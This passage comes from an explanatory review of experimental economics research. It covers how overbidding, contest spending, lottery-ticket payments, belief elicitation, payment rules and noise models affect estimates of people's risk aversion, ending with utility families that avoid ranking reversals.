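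This result suggests that risk attitudes may be more stable than Isaac and James's data imply, and that the selling task may be the exception. But the sample was small, and Engel's scoring may exaggerate risk aversion. If someone switched back and forth between the safer and riskier lotteries, Engel counted only their last switch to the riskier one, so confused choices could look cautious. The auction estimate also assumes that bidders judge their chances of winning correctly. If Engel's subjects were as pessimistic about winning as Armantier and Treich's, the close match between the two averages is partly a coincidence.

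### Regret

Bidders may also raise their bids to avoid regret. A person who loses an auction at a price they would have been willing to pay may regret not bidding more, whereas a winner often doesn't learn how much less they could have bid and still won. *Reservation Values and Regret in Laboratory First-Price Auctions* (Turocy and Watson, 2011) describes two features of the usual experiments that could strengthen the loser's regret: only the winner earns money, and the losers know that the winner earned more than they did.

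Researchers can test the regret account by changing what bidders expect to learn. Filiz-Ozbay and Ozbay (2007) found that people bid more when they knew they would see the winning bid if they lost. Telling bidders that they would see the second-highest bid if they won had no such effect. Katuščák, Michelucci and Zajíček later repeated the comparison with a larger sample and found that feedback had no consistent effect on bids, so this evidence for regret is uncertain.

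Armantier and Treich's experiment also counts against regret as the main cause of overbidding. All participants saw both bids after each round, so winners could see how much money they had wasted. Those who also got feedback on their predictions largely stopped overbidding, while the others still overbid, even though both groups had the same opportunities for regret. This fits better with the feedback having corrected their beliefs.

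### Contests with the same expected payoffs

In an auction, only the winner pays, but in many contests everyone pays for their efforts, as when firms lobby for the same government contract. In general, risk aversion has no clear effect on spending in such contests, because spending more improves the chance of winning but also makes losing more expensive.

*Resource Allocation Contests* (Schmidt, Shupp and Walker, 2003) compares three contests that are equivalent for risk-neutral players. The first awards one prize by a random draw, in which a player's chance of winning equals their share of total spending. The second awards several smaller prizes in the same way. The third divides the prize in proportion to spending, with no draw.

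Suppose two players compete for $10. If they spend x and y, the first player's expected payoff in all three contests is

10x/(x + y) − x.

In the risk-neutral equilibrium, each player spends $2.50. With CARA utility and r = 0.2, each still spends $2.50 when the prize is divided, because neither faces any risk. Each spends about $2.45 if there are four separate prizes of $2.50, and $1.90 if there is one prize of $10. Expected payoffs therefore cannot explain a difference in spending between the contests.

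Shupp, Sheremeta and colleagues (2013), in the journal version of *Resource Allocation Contests*, report that average spending was indeed lowest with a single prize. But risk attitudes alone did not explain individual choices. Schmidt and colleagues found that no distribution of risk preferences could make the pattern of play across the three contests an equilibrium. This result is stronger than rejecting a single value of r, because it also covers groups in which some people avoid risk, others seek it, and each person knows only the overall mix of preferences.

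Schmidt and colleagues combined differences in risk preferences with noise in a QRE model, which could produce patterns very similar to those in the experiment. Noise matters in contests because errors do not cancel out. In the two-player example, if the rival spends $2.50, spending $1 too much costs 17 cents and spending $1 too little costs 25 cents. If players can spend anything up to $10, they also have more room to err upwards. Noise alone can therefore raise average spending, while risk aversion can lower it in the single-prize contest, so the observed average depends on both.

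Their result shows that noise is needed, but it is weaker evidence about risk preferences, because a model that allows both errors and differences in risk attitude can fit many patterns of play. The journal version reports separate measurements of people's attitudes. Attitudes to losses predicted spending in the two contests with a random draw, where a player can easily lose money, but not in the contest that divided the prize. CRRA and CARA models have no separate term for losses, so r may partly reflect a dislike of losing money rather than of variable payoffs.

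## Lottery-ticket payments and separate measures of beliefs and risk attitudes

When researchers estimate r from bids or choices in a game, the estimate can also reflect pessimism, a dislike of losses or error. Some experimenters try to avoid this by paying people in lottery tickets, which should make risk attitudes irrelevant. Others measure beliefs and risk attitudes separately, then look at how much of the play these measures leave unexplained.

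### Why tickets should remove risk aversion

In the binary lottery procedure, the points people earn are tickets in a draw for a fixed prize. Cedric Smith proposed the idea in 1961, and Roth and Malouf first used it in an experiment in 1979. Suppose each point in the Safe-or-Risky game is a 1% chance of winning $100. Safe then gives Row a 5% chance of the prize, while Risky gives an 11% chance if Column plays Left and no chance if Column plays Right.

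Let u be Row's utility for money. With t tickets, Row's expected utility is

(t/100) × u($100) + (1 − t/100) × u($0) = u($0) + (t/100) × (u($100) − u($0)).

This is linear in t, whatever the shape of u. Averaging over Column's choices replaces t with the expected number of tickets, so Row should pick the action with the most tickets on average. If Column plays Left half the time, Risky is the better choice, with an average of 5.5 tickets against 5.

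Berg, Rietz and Dickhaut (2008), in *On the Performance of the Lottery Procedure for Controlling Risk Preferences*, point out that experimenters can use the same method to induce other risk attitudes. If the chance of winning rises with the square of a person's points, for example, that person should seek risk in points.

The proof assumes that Row combines the uncertainty about Column and the uncertainty of the draw into one overall chance of winning, which is 5.5% for Risky. Economists call this assumption the reduction of compound lotteries. A Row player who instead treats tickets like money and values them by the square root of their number still prefers Safe.

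Given reduction, the procedure requires only that people prefer a higher chance of the prize to a lower one. It should therefore also work for people who distort probabilities, as long as a higher probability always feels higher to them.

### Tests with simple lotteries

In *Money does Not Induce Risk Neutral Behavior* (1995; journal version 1999), Selten, Sadrieh and Abbink paid one group in tickets and another in money for choosing between lotteries and valuing them. The ticket group deviated significantly more from risk neutrality. The gap widened when people had easy access to each lottery's expected value and average spread, even though this should have made it easier to maximise expected tickets.

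Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout came to a more favourable conclusion in *Inducing Risk Neutral Preferences with Binary Lotteries* (2012, published 2013). They simplified the test so that it did not depend on strategic behaviour or on how people treat a series of choices. People who chose between money lotteries were generally risk averse, and paying them in lottery tickets instead moved choices significantly towards risk neutrality. The shift also appeared when people made several choices and only one counted towards payment.

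Lottery-ticket payments can move people towards risk neutrality and still leave most of them far from it. Oechssler and Sofianos (2019), in *The Binary Lottery Procedure does not induce risk neutrality*, gave 119 people in Heidelberg two standard risk tasks in which each token was a 1% chance of winning €5. In one task, people chose among four coin-toss lotteries. Only 34% chose the lottery with the highest average, which paid 72 or 16 tokens and averaged 44. Another 58% chose one of the two safer lotteries, which averaged 38 and 40 tokens.

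The other task was a list of ten choices like the one that accompanied Game 4. Only 17% of people switched to the riskier lottery at the point where it began to offer more expected tickets, and 74% switched later. Just 11 of the 110 people with usable answers in both tasks chose as if risk neutral in both. Earlier studies in the same laboratory had given 998 people the same list with money payoffs, and the share who appeared risk neutral ranged from 15% to 26%.

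The incentives were weak. Switching one row too early or too late cost less than one euro cent on average, because only one of the two tasks and one row of the list counted for payment. But the cost was about the same in both directions, so careless mistakes alone do not explain why so many more people switched late than early. A habit of switching near the middle of the list could explain part of the difference.

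The published version, *The Binary Lottery Procedure does not induce risk neutrality* (Kirchkamp, Oechssler and Sofianos, 2021), again found no significant difference in the distribution of choices between lottery-ticket and money payments. However, a structural model gave modest evidence of a slight shift towards risk neutrality. This narrows the disagreement with Harrison and colleagues to the size of the shift.

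Tickets clearly affect choices when experimenters use them to create large differences in incentives. Berg and colleagues describe a 1986 experiment in which people chose between bets with the same average number of points. One group had a payment schedule that should make them risk averse in points, and the other had one that should make them risk seeking. Most people in the risk-averse group chose the less variable bet, and for some pairs of bets everyone did. People in the other group nearly always chose the more variable bet. Both groups evidently understood that tickets mattered, even if people in other experiments did not maximise expected tickets exactly.

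Difficulty with averaging may account for some of the remaining caution. In *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, Oprea (2024) split guaranteed payments into parts so that they resembled lotteries. Although these payments carried no risk, people valued them with many of the same distortions as real lotteries, often equally strong. Someone who finds it hard to average 72 and 16 may make similar errors whether the numbers are euros or tickets.

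Experimenters can instead reduce the risk itself. Oechssler and Sofianos cite an auction experiment by Kirchkamp, Reiss and Sadrieh that paid each person their average earnings from many auctions, for example 50, with the same bidding rule. Averaging 50 independent auctions cuts the standard deviation of earnings by a factor of about seven. Bids were much closer to the risk-neutral prediction. This supports risk aversion as a cause of overbidding, because averaging does not by itself raise a pessimistic bidder's estimate of the chance of winning. But if bidders saw the results of all the auctions, they may also have learned their chances faster.

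### Tickets in auctions

*Inducing Risk-Neutral Preferences* (Walker, Smith and Cox, 1990) was among the first papers to test lottery-ticket payments in first-price auctions. Berg and colleagues pooled its data with Harrison's and Rietz's, all from four-bidder auctions, and measured how much overbidding rose with each extra dollar of value. The last column of the table gives the r that would produce each slope under the CRRA bidding formula, (n − 1)v/(n − r).

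| Payment and earlier experience | Extra overbidding per dollar of value | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Money | 10.7 cents | 0.50 |
| Tickets, after auctions for money | 11.0 cents | 0.51 |
| Tickets, no earlier auctions | 5.4 cents | 0.27 |
| Tickets, after auctions for tickets | 0.7 cents | 0.04 |
| Tickets, after second-price auctions for tickets | −1.1 cents | −0.06 |

People who had already bid for money kept the same slope when payment changed to tickets. Rietz (1993), in *Implementing and Testing Risk-Preference-Induction Mechanisms in Experimental Sealed-Bid Auctions*, calls this carry-over hysteresis. He finds that tickets work better when the procedure is very transparent and people first learn it in a simple setting. Second-price auctions are one such setting, because the winner pays the second-highest bid and the best strategy is to bid one's value.

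The halved slope among beginners is hard to attribute to pessimism, since being paid in tickets gives bidders no information about their chances of winning the auction. The near-zero slopes after practice are less clear evidence, because practice can also correct beliefs. But experience in auctions was not enough on its own, since the people who had practised with money did not change.

Cox and Oaxaca (1995), in *Inducing Risk-Neutral Preferences*, reanalysed data from many auction designs and concluded that tickets do not induce risk-neutral bidding. The slopes also do not capture all of the overbidding. In the money auctions, even people with low values bid more than the risk-neutral amount. Berg and colleagues attribute this to a separate pleasure in winning that tickets would not remove.

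### Why ticket-paid players still look risk averse

The estimated r for Ochs's ticket-paid subjects was 0.42, too far above zero for chance to be a likely reason.

The simplest explanation is that people treated lottery tickets like money, as many participants in Heidelberg seem to have done. Those participants faced coins and dice, so their caution had nothing to do with an opponent.

Paying in lottery tickets would also not remove a dislike of strategic uncertainty. Under second-order expected utility, the value of the draw is linear in the number of tickets, but the player still applies a concave function to the uncertainty about the opponent. Such a player does not reduce the two stages to a single probability, so the proof does not apply.

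The estimate could also reflect mistaken beliefs. In the version with a top prize of 9, Column players chose Left 26% of the time, which made Up worth 1.6 points more than Down on average. A Row player who thought the figure was 18% would expect an advantage of only 0.8 points. But Row players played about 60 rounds, so they had many chances to correct such an error.

None of these explanations involves a dislike of variable money earnings in the usual sense. In Ochs's data, r is therefore best interpreted as a measure of how far people's responses to larger payoffs fall short of proportional. The same may be partly true of games A to D, where money payments produced nearly the same estimate of r.

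### Games with only two outcomes

Risk attitudes also don't matter, even without lottery tickets, if each player can only win or lose the game. Expected utility then depends only on the probability of winning, so a very cautious player and a risk-seeking one have the same best choices.

Barry O'Neill used such a game in 1987. Each player has four cards (an ace, a two, a three and a joker), and the players each show one card at the same time. Row wins if both show jokers or if they show two different number cards, and Column wins otherwise. In equilibrium, each player shows the joker 40% of the time and each number card 20% of the time, and Row wins 40% of the rounds.

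The 25 pairs of players came close to this on average over 105 rounds. Row players showed the joker about 36% of the time and Column players about 43%. Risk aversion cannot explain either deviation. Second-order expected utility also cannot explain them, because players here, like those in the constant-sum Bonn games, have nothing to hedge.

Random choice can explain both deviations. If payoffs are 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, a logit QRE with a precision of 12 predicts 36% jokers for Row and 43% for Column. Noise makes both players use the joker less. But when Row plays fewer jokers, Column's joker wins more often, which pushes Column's frequency above 40%. One parameter matches both frequencies without curved utility.

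The players in O'Neill's game met repeatedly, so their total winnings could take many values, and a risk-averse player might care about the spread of the total. Wooders and Shachat, in *On the Irrelevance of Risk Attitudes in Repeated Two-Outcome Games*, prove that risk aversion does not change the prediction. When two players play a finite series of strictly competitive games with two outcomes each, in any Nash equilibrium of the series they play an equilibrium of each round's game. The proof assumes only that people prefer winning more.

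To see why, suppose Column shows the joker 40% of the time in every round. Row then wins 40% of the time with any card, so changing cards cannot make Row's total safer. For more than two players, Wooders and Shachat prove a similar result for subgame-perfect equilibria, in which players also respond optimally after any earlier moves.

### Beliefs and choices from the same people

Friedman and Ward, whose subjects stated beliefs as well as choosing actions, combined a player with two possible payoffs and a player with three. Payoffs are percentage chances of winning a prize, with Row's first:

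| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | X, 0 | 0, 20 |
| Down | 0, 20 | 20, 0 |

Each person kept one role and played the game with six values of X in random order. Column can get only 0 or 20, so the curvature of Column's utility should not matter, but the curvature of Row's can because Row can also get X.

Friedman and Ward tested two conditions on actions and two on beliefs. Given their stated beliefs, people should choose the better action more than half the time, and choose an action more often when its expected payoff rises. Their beliefs should be centred on what opponents do, and should shift in the same direction as opponents' behaviour. The data satisfied the second condition in each pair, which concerns changes, but not the first, which concerns levels.

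Row players violated the one-half rule over some range of beliefs in every version of the game, but Column players did not. Curvature could matter only for Row players. Every violation involved an action with a higher expected payoff and a higher chance of paying nothing.

In the version where X is 80, for example, concave utility can explain why Row players switched to Up at a stated belief of about 35% rather than 20%. The assumption that they simply chose the action more likely to pay something fits less well, because they would then have switched at 50%.

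When X was large, Column players expected Row to choose Up overwhelmingly, but Row's choices stayed fairly close to half and half. Row players' beliefs were only slightly biased towards half and half. Friedman and Ward suggest that the more uneven payoffs in Row's role led people to think harder about their opponent. Consistent with this, people who had been playing as Row showed more strategic sophistication in a separate set of games that were the same for everyone.

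To compare noise in beliefs with noise in choices, Friedman and Ward calculated how often people would have chosen each action if they had always picked the best response to their stated beliefs. They then calculated the frequencies for people with correct beliefs but noisy choices. Neither calculation matched the actual frequencies well. The version with noisy choices was closer for Row, and the version with noisy beliefs was closer for Column. In a model that allows only noisy choices, Column's mistaken beliefs would therefore appear as errors in choosing.

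Stated beliefs may be inaccurate reports of what people think. Under mild assumptions about these errors, Friedman and Ward can still conclude that the underlying beliefs are noisy and that the conditions fail. Their evidence for concave utility is therefore stronger than evidence from choices alone. However, these players, like Ochs's subjects, behaved in a way that expected-utility maximisers paid in lottery tickets should not.

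### Strategic uncertainty and known risk

Separate measures of beliefs and risk attitudes let researchers test whether people treat another person's choice like a known risk. Suppose Row's choices between ordinary lotteries show square-root utility for money. In the Safe-or-Risky game, Row should choose Risky if the chance of Left is above 67%. A Row player who states a belief of 75% but usually picks Safe seems to dislike strategic uncertainty in particular, while one who states 60% but usually picks Risky seems to like it.

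Ivanov (2011) used people's choices and stated beliefs in one-shot games to classify their attitudes to strategic uncertainty in this sense. Nearly half were neutral, and more people liked it than disliked it. These results make it doubtful that a general dislike of depending on others explains safe play, though it may matter for some people. The classification could be inaccurate, because an error in the stated belief or in r would look like an attitude to strategic uncertainty.

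Experiments with stated beliefs also give mixed evidence for ordinary risk aversion. Friedman and Ward note that earlier ones by Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker and by Rey-Biel found little sign of it, and they cite Ivanov as an exception. Researchers who ran game experiments without stated beliefs may therefore have attributed to risk aversion some choices that came from mistaken beliefs, as happened in the auction estimates.

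### How risk aversion distorts stated beliefs

Experimenters often pay for accurate beliefs, and risk-averse people may then misreport what they think. Under the widely used quadratic scoring rule, a person who reports a probability θ for an event earns

1 − (1 − θ)² if it happens, and 1 − θ² if it does not.

If the person's true belief is π, the expected payment is highest when 2π(1 − θ) = 2(1 − π)θ, which gives θ = π. A risk-neutral person should therefore report honestly. But a report of one half earns 0.75 whatever happens, so it attracts anyone who dislikes risk.

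*Eliciting Subjective Probabilities with Binary Lotteries* (Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout, 2012) gives an example that corresponds to an r of 0.43. In it, someone who believes an event has a 30% chance reports 34%, and someone who believes it has a 70% chance reports 66%.

These distortions can bias estimates of r from a game in either direction. In Friedman and Ward's game with X at 80, a Row player with square-root utility should switch actions at a true belief of 33%. If the experimenter paid for beliefs in money under the quadratic rule, this player would report 37% at that point and appear to have an r of 0.63 instead of 0.5. In the Safe-or-Risky game, the same person switches at 67% but would report 63% and appear to have an r of about 0.42.

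Harrison and colleagues tested whether tickets reduce the distortion. They showed 138 people a spinning cage of 100 red and white balls and asked each person to estimate the chance of drawing red, once. Half could earn up to $50 under the quadratic rule, while the others earned tickets for a $50 prize. Reports were on average 14.2 percentage points from 50% in the money group and 18.7 points in the ticket group. The ticket group's reports were also closer to the true proportion of red balls, with an average error of 12.8 points, compared with 15.2 in the money group.

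Both differences were statistically significant and in the direction that risk aversion predicts. Tickets seem to have worked better here than in Heidelberg, perhaps because people made only one decision and the prize was ten times as large.

Reports of a whole probability distribution should need less correction for risk attitudes than reports of a single probability. In *Eliciting Subjective Probability Distributions with Binary Lotteries*, Harrison, Martínez-Correa and colleagues (2014) had 126 people spread 100 tokens over ten ranges for the percentage of red balls. At ordinary levels of risk aversion, theory predicts almost no distortion under this version of the scoring rule. Reports under ticket and money payments differed by about two percentage points, which was not statistically significant. This suggests that tickets do not introduce a large distortion of their own.

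Paying for both beliefs and actions creates another problem. A Row player who chooses Risky loses if Column plays Right, and can insure against this by overstating the chance of Right in the belief task. The reported belief then looks too pessimistic to explain the choice of Risky. Paying for only one of the two tasks, chosen at random, removes this incentive for an expected-utility maximiser, but such payment rules can also affect choices.

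### How the payment rule changes revealed risk attitudes

In *Paradoxes and Mechanisms for Choice under Risk*, Cox, Sadiraj and Schmidt offered the same five pairs of lotteries under seven payment rules. In one pair, people chose between a sure $6 and an 80% chance of $10. The table shows how often they took the sure amount under five of the rules, along with the estimated probability of a risky choice across all pairs.

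| What counted for payment | Took the sure $6 | Risky choice, all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| The person's only decision | 16% | 72% |
| Every decision, paid immediately | 23% | 80% |
| One of five at random, pairs not shown in advance | 45% | 56% |
| One of five at random, pairs shown in advance | 50% | 62% |
| Every decision, with separate draws at the end | 53% | 57% |

In the CRRA form, only someone with r above 0.56 should prefer the sure $6. The share of people who appear that risk averse therefore ranges from about one in six to more than half, depending on how the experimenter pays them.

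The payment rule can change a person's choices even if their utility function is fixed. Cox and colleagues give the example of a choice between a sure $30 and an even chance of $100 or nothing. Someone with square-root utility for total earnings takes the $30 if offered the choice once. If the choice is offered twice and each decision is paid immediately, the same person should gamble in the first round. Winning $100 makes a second gamble attractive, and after a loss the person can still take the sure $30.

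Paying for one decision at random avoids this effect on earnings but requires another assumption, called independence, that people treat each choice as if it were the only one, even though each is part of a larger lottery over all their choices. Harrison and Swarthout also found that estimated risk preferences differ between payment procedures that need this assumption and those that do not.

The resulting bias can favour the risky option. In *Eliciting Risk Preferences Using Choice Lists*, Freeman, Halevy and Kneeland found that online workers chose a risky lottery over a sure payment 23% of the time when they faced that choice alone and 45% of the time when it was part of a list. One possible reason is that the "sure" payment in a list is not guaranteed, because the experimenter may select a different row for payment.

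An r estimated from a lottery list therefore may not apply to a game with a different payment rule. Most lottery lists pay for one randomly chosen row. If a game pays after every round, its rule is closest to the one under which Cox and colleagues saw the most risk taking. Even people with stable preferences and correct beliefs could then show different values of r in the two tasks.

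## How noise passes for risk aversion when people choose alone

Lottery lists have another weakness besides their payment rules. Even with no opponent to misjudge, someone who makes a few careless choices can look more or less risk averse than they are, because the mistakes may not cancel out.

### The list of ten choices

The best-known list is from Holt and Laury's *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects* (2002). The Game 4 players completed a close copy of it. In the original, the safe lottery pays $2.00 or $1.60, and the risky one pays $3.85 or $0.10. In both lists, the chance of the higher payoff rises to 100% in the last row, and a risk-neutral person takes the safe lottery only in the first four rows.

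Researchers usually convert the number of safe choices into a range for r. Under CRRA utility, four safe choices imply an r between −0.15 and 0.15, five imply 0.15 to 0.41, and six imply 0.41 to 0.68. About two-thirds of Holt and Laury's 212 subjects made more than four safe choices.

Holt and Laury then multiplied every payoff by 20, 50 or 90, sometimes for real money and sometimes hypothetically. The table shows the average number of safe choices.

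| Stakes | Real money | Hypothetical |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.2 | |
| 20 times | 6.0 | 4.9 |
| 50 times | 6.8 | 5.1 |
| 90 times | 7.2 | 5.3 |

At the highest stakes, the safe lottery paid $180 or $144 and the risky one $346.50 or $9. Six of the 18 people who faced this list took the risky lottery only in the last row, where it was certain to pay $346.50. When people returned to the original stakes, their choices were about as cautious as at the start.

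Neither of the usual utility functions fits this pattern. CRRA utility predicts the same number of safe choices at any stakes. CARA utility with r = 0.2 predicts five safe choices at the original stakes, which is about right, but nine at 20 times the stakes. Holt and Laury therefore fitted a function that combines the two forms, along with a noise parameter. In their estimates, relative risk aversion (the r of the CRRA form) rises from about 0.3 at $2 to about 1.2 at $180.

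### When mistakes look like caution

Suppose a risk-neutral person completes the list but mistakenly reverses a random quarter of their choices. On average, they lose one of their four safe choices and gain one and a half from the six rows where they meant to take the risk. The expected number of safe choices rises from 4 to 4.5, which looks like mild risk aversion. The bias arises because a mistake can add a safe choice in more rows than it can remove one.

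People can make mistakes without revealing them by switching back and forth. If half of risk-neutral people switched at the right row and the other half picked a switching point at random, the average number of safe choices would also be 4.5. In Holt and Laury's first list, 184 of the 212 people never switched back to the safe lottery. If each choice had a one-in-four chance of being a mistake, only about 11% of risk-neutral people would never have switched back.

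The size of the bias depends on which mistakes people make. In the last row, choosing the safe lottery means accepting $2.00 instead of a certain $3.85, which few people would do by accident. Under a logit rule with a precision of 1.5 per dollar, a risk-neutral person makes mistakes in about 24% of choices, but mostly in the middle rows, where the two lotteries have similar average payoffs. The expected number of safe choices is therefore only about 4.1.

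Random mistakes by risk-neutral people cannot explain the averages of 6.0 to 7.2 safe choices at higher stakes, because even someone who tosses a coin in every row makes only five on average. For someone whose true count is above five, mistakes lower the count and hide some of their risk aversion. Making fewer mistakes at high stakes could therefore be enough to make people look more cautious, but their consistency barely changed. About 6.6% of people switched back in the final low-stakes list, compared with about 5.5% at the two highest stakes.

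Converting the number of safe choices into r creates a separate problem because it assumes a particular shape of utility. Suppose someone's utility is 0 for $0.10, 0.55 for $1.60, 0.56 for $2.00 and 1 for $3.85. This person makes five safe choices, so the CRRA scale classes them as risk averse. They try hard to avoid the $0.10 payoff, but they would give up a sure $2.00 for a gamble between $1.60 and $3.85 with the same average. According to *A Non-Parametric Test of Risk Aversion* (2023), assuming CRRA utility raises the share of choices that count as risk averse from 30% to almost 70%.

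### Reversing the bias

If mistakes cause part of the apparent risk aversion, a different list of choices could reverse the effect. Andersson, Holm and colleagues (2016) tested this with a large sample of Danish adults in *Risk Aversion Relates to Cognitive Ability*. Earlier studies had found that people with lower cognitive ability were more risk averse. Andersson and colleagues suspected that these people were just making more mistakes, on lists where mistakes look like risk aversion.

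They used two lists of ten choices in which a coin toss decided every payoff. In the first, the safe lottery paid 30 or 50 Danish kroner, and the risky one paid 5 or an amount that rose from 60 to 220. In the second, the safe lottery paid 25 or 45, and the risky one paid 5 or an amount that rose from 40 to 215. The table shows the expected number of safe choices for someone with an r of 0.25, about the average in their data.

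| | No mistakes | A quarter of choices reversed | r implied by the noisy count |
|---|---|---|---|
| First list | 3 | 4 | 0.31 to 0.44 |
| Second list | 6 | 5.5 | about 0.15 |

The same mistakes make this person look more risk averse on the first list and less risk averse on the second.

In Andersson and colleagues' 2013 working paper, people with higher scores on an intelligence test made fewer safe choices on the first list (a correlation of −0.07) and more on the second (0.11). Both correlations are small but statistically significant, and both kept their signs among the 905 people who completed both lists. If intelligence had a stable link to risk aversion, the correlation would have the same sign on both lists.

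Andersson and colleagues then fitted a model to both lists together. When they let only r vary with test scores, higher scorers appeared slightly less risk averse. When they let noise vary too, higher scorers were less noisy, and the relationship between test scores and r was no longer significant. But people who scored higher on agreeableness or openness in a personality test had higher estimates of r, and letting noise vary hardly changed this.

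In a later paper, *Robust Inference in Risk Elicitation Tasks*, Andersson, Holm and colleagues (2018) also recommend both using lists whose biases run in opposite directions and letting the amount of noise differ between people. Balancing the lists is not enough by itself, because the biases cancel exactly only if people's true switching points are equally far from the middle of each list.

### Why a more risk-averse person may seem to gamble more

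Adding noise to a model of choice can correct for mistakes, but the usual way of doing this creates a new problem. Suppose people choose between a sure $10 and an even chance of $4 or $16. Both options average $10, so a more risk-averse person should choose the sure $10 more often. The table applies the logit rule to CRRA utility, (x^(1−r) − 1)/(1 − r), with a precision of 5 for everyone. (At r = 1, the utility function is the natural logarithm. The last column uses a different rule, explained below.)

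| r | Sure amount worth as much as the gamble | Difference in utility | Takes the $10, logit | Takes the $10, contextual utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10.00 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | $9.00 | 0.325 | 84% | 60% |
| 1 | $8.00 | 0.223 | 75% | 69% |
| 2 | $6.40 | 0.056 | 57% | 82% |
| 3 | $5.49 | 0.012 | 51% | 88% |

Someone with r = 3 values the gamble at little more than half its average, yet the logit rule predicts that they take it almost half the time. This happens because raising r also makes the utility function flatter at these amounts. Near $10, an extra dollar adds about 0.32 units of utility when r is 0.5 but only 0.001 when r is 3. All differences in utility shrink, so the same amount of noise has more influence on the choice.

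*Stochastically More Risk Averse* (Wilcox, 2011) proposed a natural standard for such models. One person is stochastically more risk averse than another if the first is more likely to choose the safer option in every pair where the riskier option is a more spread-out version of the safer one with the same average payoff. The logit rule with CRRA utility fails this standard, as the table shows.

His solution, called contextual utility, divides the difference in utility by the difference between the utilities of the best and worst outcomes in the pair:

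Pr(safe) = F(λ(E[u(safe)] − E[u(risky)]) / (u(best) − u(worst))).

F is the logistic or normal curve. In the example, the fraction equals the utility gain from $4 to $10 divided by the gain from $4 to $16, minus one half. More concave utility always raises the first gain's share of the second, because more of the total gain comes from the first six dollars. The probability of taking the $10 therefore rises steadily with r, as the last column shows. Goeree and colleagues used much the same idea when they rescaled utility in Game 4 to run from 0 to 1.

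Wilcox also tested contextual utility on lottery choices that Hey and Orme published in 1994. It explained the choices at least as well as the other ways of adding noise, and it predicted choices not used in the estimation especially well.

Contextual utility works for pairs with the same three outcomes, but Apesteguia and Ballester showed in 2018 that it can fail when there are more. Suppose both options in the example have an added 50% chance of paying nothing, so the outcomes are $0, $4, $10 and $16. With CARA utility and a precision of 5, contextual utility predicts that someone with r = 0.1 takes the safer option 55% of the time, and someone with r = 1 only 51% of the time. The more risk-averse person cares almost entirely about the chance of getting nothing, which is the same for both options, so the other outcomes hardly affect their choice.

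### Drawing a new risk attitude each time

Apesteguia and Ballester proposed putting the randomness in r instead. In a random-parameter model, a person draws a value of r for each decision and then chooses without error. In the Safe-or-Risky game, with Left and Right equally likely, a CRRA player prefers Risky if r is below about 0.12, so raising every value of r in the distribution can never make the player choose Risky more often. For example, if r is normally distributed with a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.2, the player chooses Risky about 19% of the time. If the mean rises to 0.5, this falls to about 3%.

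These models allow too little noise in some choices. Anyone with a positive r prefers the sure $10 to the even chance of $4 or $16, so a person who always draws a positive r would never take the gamble, but real people sometimes do. Researchers often deal with this by adding a tremble, a small probability of choosing at random, which brings back the kind of error that biased the lottery lists.

### Why more flexible noise does not solve the problem

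The logit table used the same precision for everyone. Sung and Wincelberg (2026) prove in *Risk Aversion Reversals* that estimating each person's noise separately does not fix the ranking for CRRA or CARA utility.

They illustrate the problem with two people, Anne and Bob. Anne is more risk averse, with an r of 0.8 to Bob's 0.3, and less noisy, with a noise variance of 0.5 to his 1. The table shows how often each would take the sure amount under the model, first at the stakes shown and then with every payoff tripled.

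| Sure amount or even chance | Anne | Bob | Anne, tripled | Bob, tripled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $8, or $4 and $12 | 60% | 57% | 62% | 65% |
| $10, or $4 and $16 | 65% | 62% | 69% | 74% |
| $14, or $6 and $22 | 64% | 63% | 68% | 77% |

Anne is more cautious than Bob at the original stakes but less cautious at the higher ones. With CRRA utility, multiplying payoffs by k multiplies utility differences by k^(1−r). Tripling the stakes therefore makes Bob's differences about 2.2 times as large, but Anne's only about 1.2 times. For the second pair, the order reverses once payoffs rise by about 65%.

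A researcher who saw only the choices at tripled stakes would find that Bob played safe more often than Anne, but ranking the two by their estimated r would still place him as less risk averse.

The proof that such reversals always occur has three steps. First, raising the stakes can make the ratio of Bob's difference in utility to Anne's arbitrarily large. Second, replacing the gamble with a small chance of the gamble and a large chance of the sure amount shrinks both differences in the same proportion. Third, when both differences are close to zero, any smooth noise curve is almost a straight line through 50%. If Bob's difference is large enough relative to Anne's, his probability of playing safe must therefore be further above 50% than hers, however noisy each person's choices are. For CARA utility, adding the same large amount to every payoff has the same effect as raising the stakes.

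Sung and Wincelberg show that letting noise depend on the pair of lotteries doesn't help either, provided that similar pairs have similar amounts of noise. This result covers rules in which noise rises smoothly with a lottery's variance, but not contextual utility, where adding even a tiny chance of an extreme outcome makes the noise jump. But the example with four outcomes showed that contextual utility can produce reversals too.

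Applying the noise to certainty equivalents, as Sandomirskiy and colleagues do in games, can also produce reversals. If everyone has the same noise, a more risk-averse person chooses a sure amount over a gamble more often under this rule. But when both options are risky, the more risk-averse person can choose the safer one less often. In the earlier example with a 50% chance of nothing, a logit rule over CARA certainty equivalents with a precision of 1 predicts that someone with r = 0.1 takes the safer option 62% of the time, compared with 50% for someone with r = 1.

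The proof also does not cover a model in which each person chooses their preferred option with the same probability every time. If Anne's probability is higher than Bob's, she takes the safer option more often in every such pair. But in this model, a mistake that costs one cent is as likely as one that costs $100.

Sung and Wincelberg cite an experiment by Bruner in which the more risk-averse people were, the less often they chose the riskier of two options with the same average payoff. This fits common sense, but CRRA and CARA models predict the opposite for some lotteries.

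### Utility functions that avoid reversals

The problem comes from how quickly the curves flatten. At high payoffs, the curvature of Anne's CRRA utility becomes tiny relative to Bob's, so no fixed adjustment for noise can make up for it. Sung and Wincelberg prove that for a more risk-averse person A and a less risk-averse person B, reversals are unavoidable exactly when the ratio u″_B/u″_A has no upper limit. (The second derivative u″ measures how fast the slope of utility changes.)

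They propose three families of functions that keep this ratio within limits. Two of them mix a less concave function g with a more concave function f:

u(x) = w f(x) + (1 − w) g(x).

The sum-power family uses two CRRA functions with different values of r, and the sum-ex family uses two CARA functions. Everyone has the same two functions, f and g, and a person who puts more weight w on f is more risk averse. For example, if Anne's weight is 0.6 and Bob's is 0.2, there are no reversals between them under a logit rule as long as Anne's precision is at least twice Bob's. Anne may still gamble more often than Bob if she is much noisier than that, but this prediction no longer follows from the utility functions alone.

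The third family, equicautious HARA, includes √(x + c), in which a smaller c means more risk aversion. Letting people differ in c rather than r keeps their utility curves from growing ever further apart at high payoffs.

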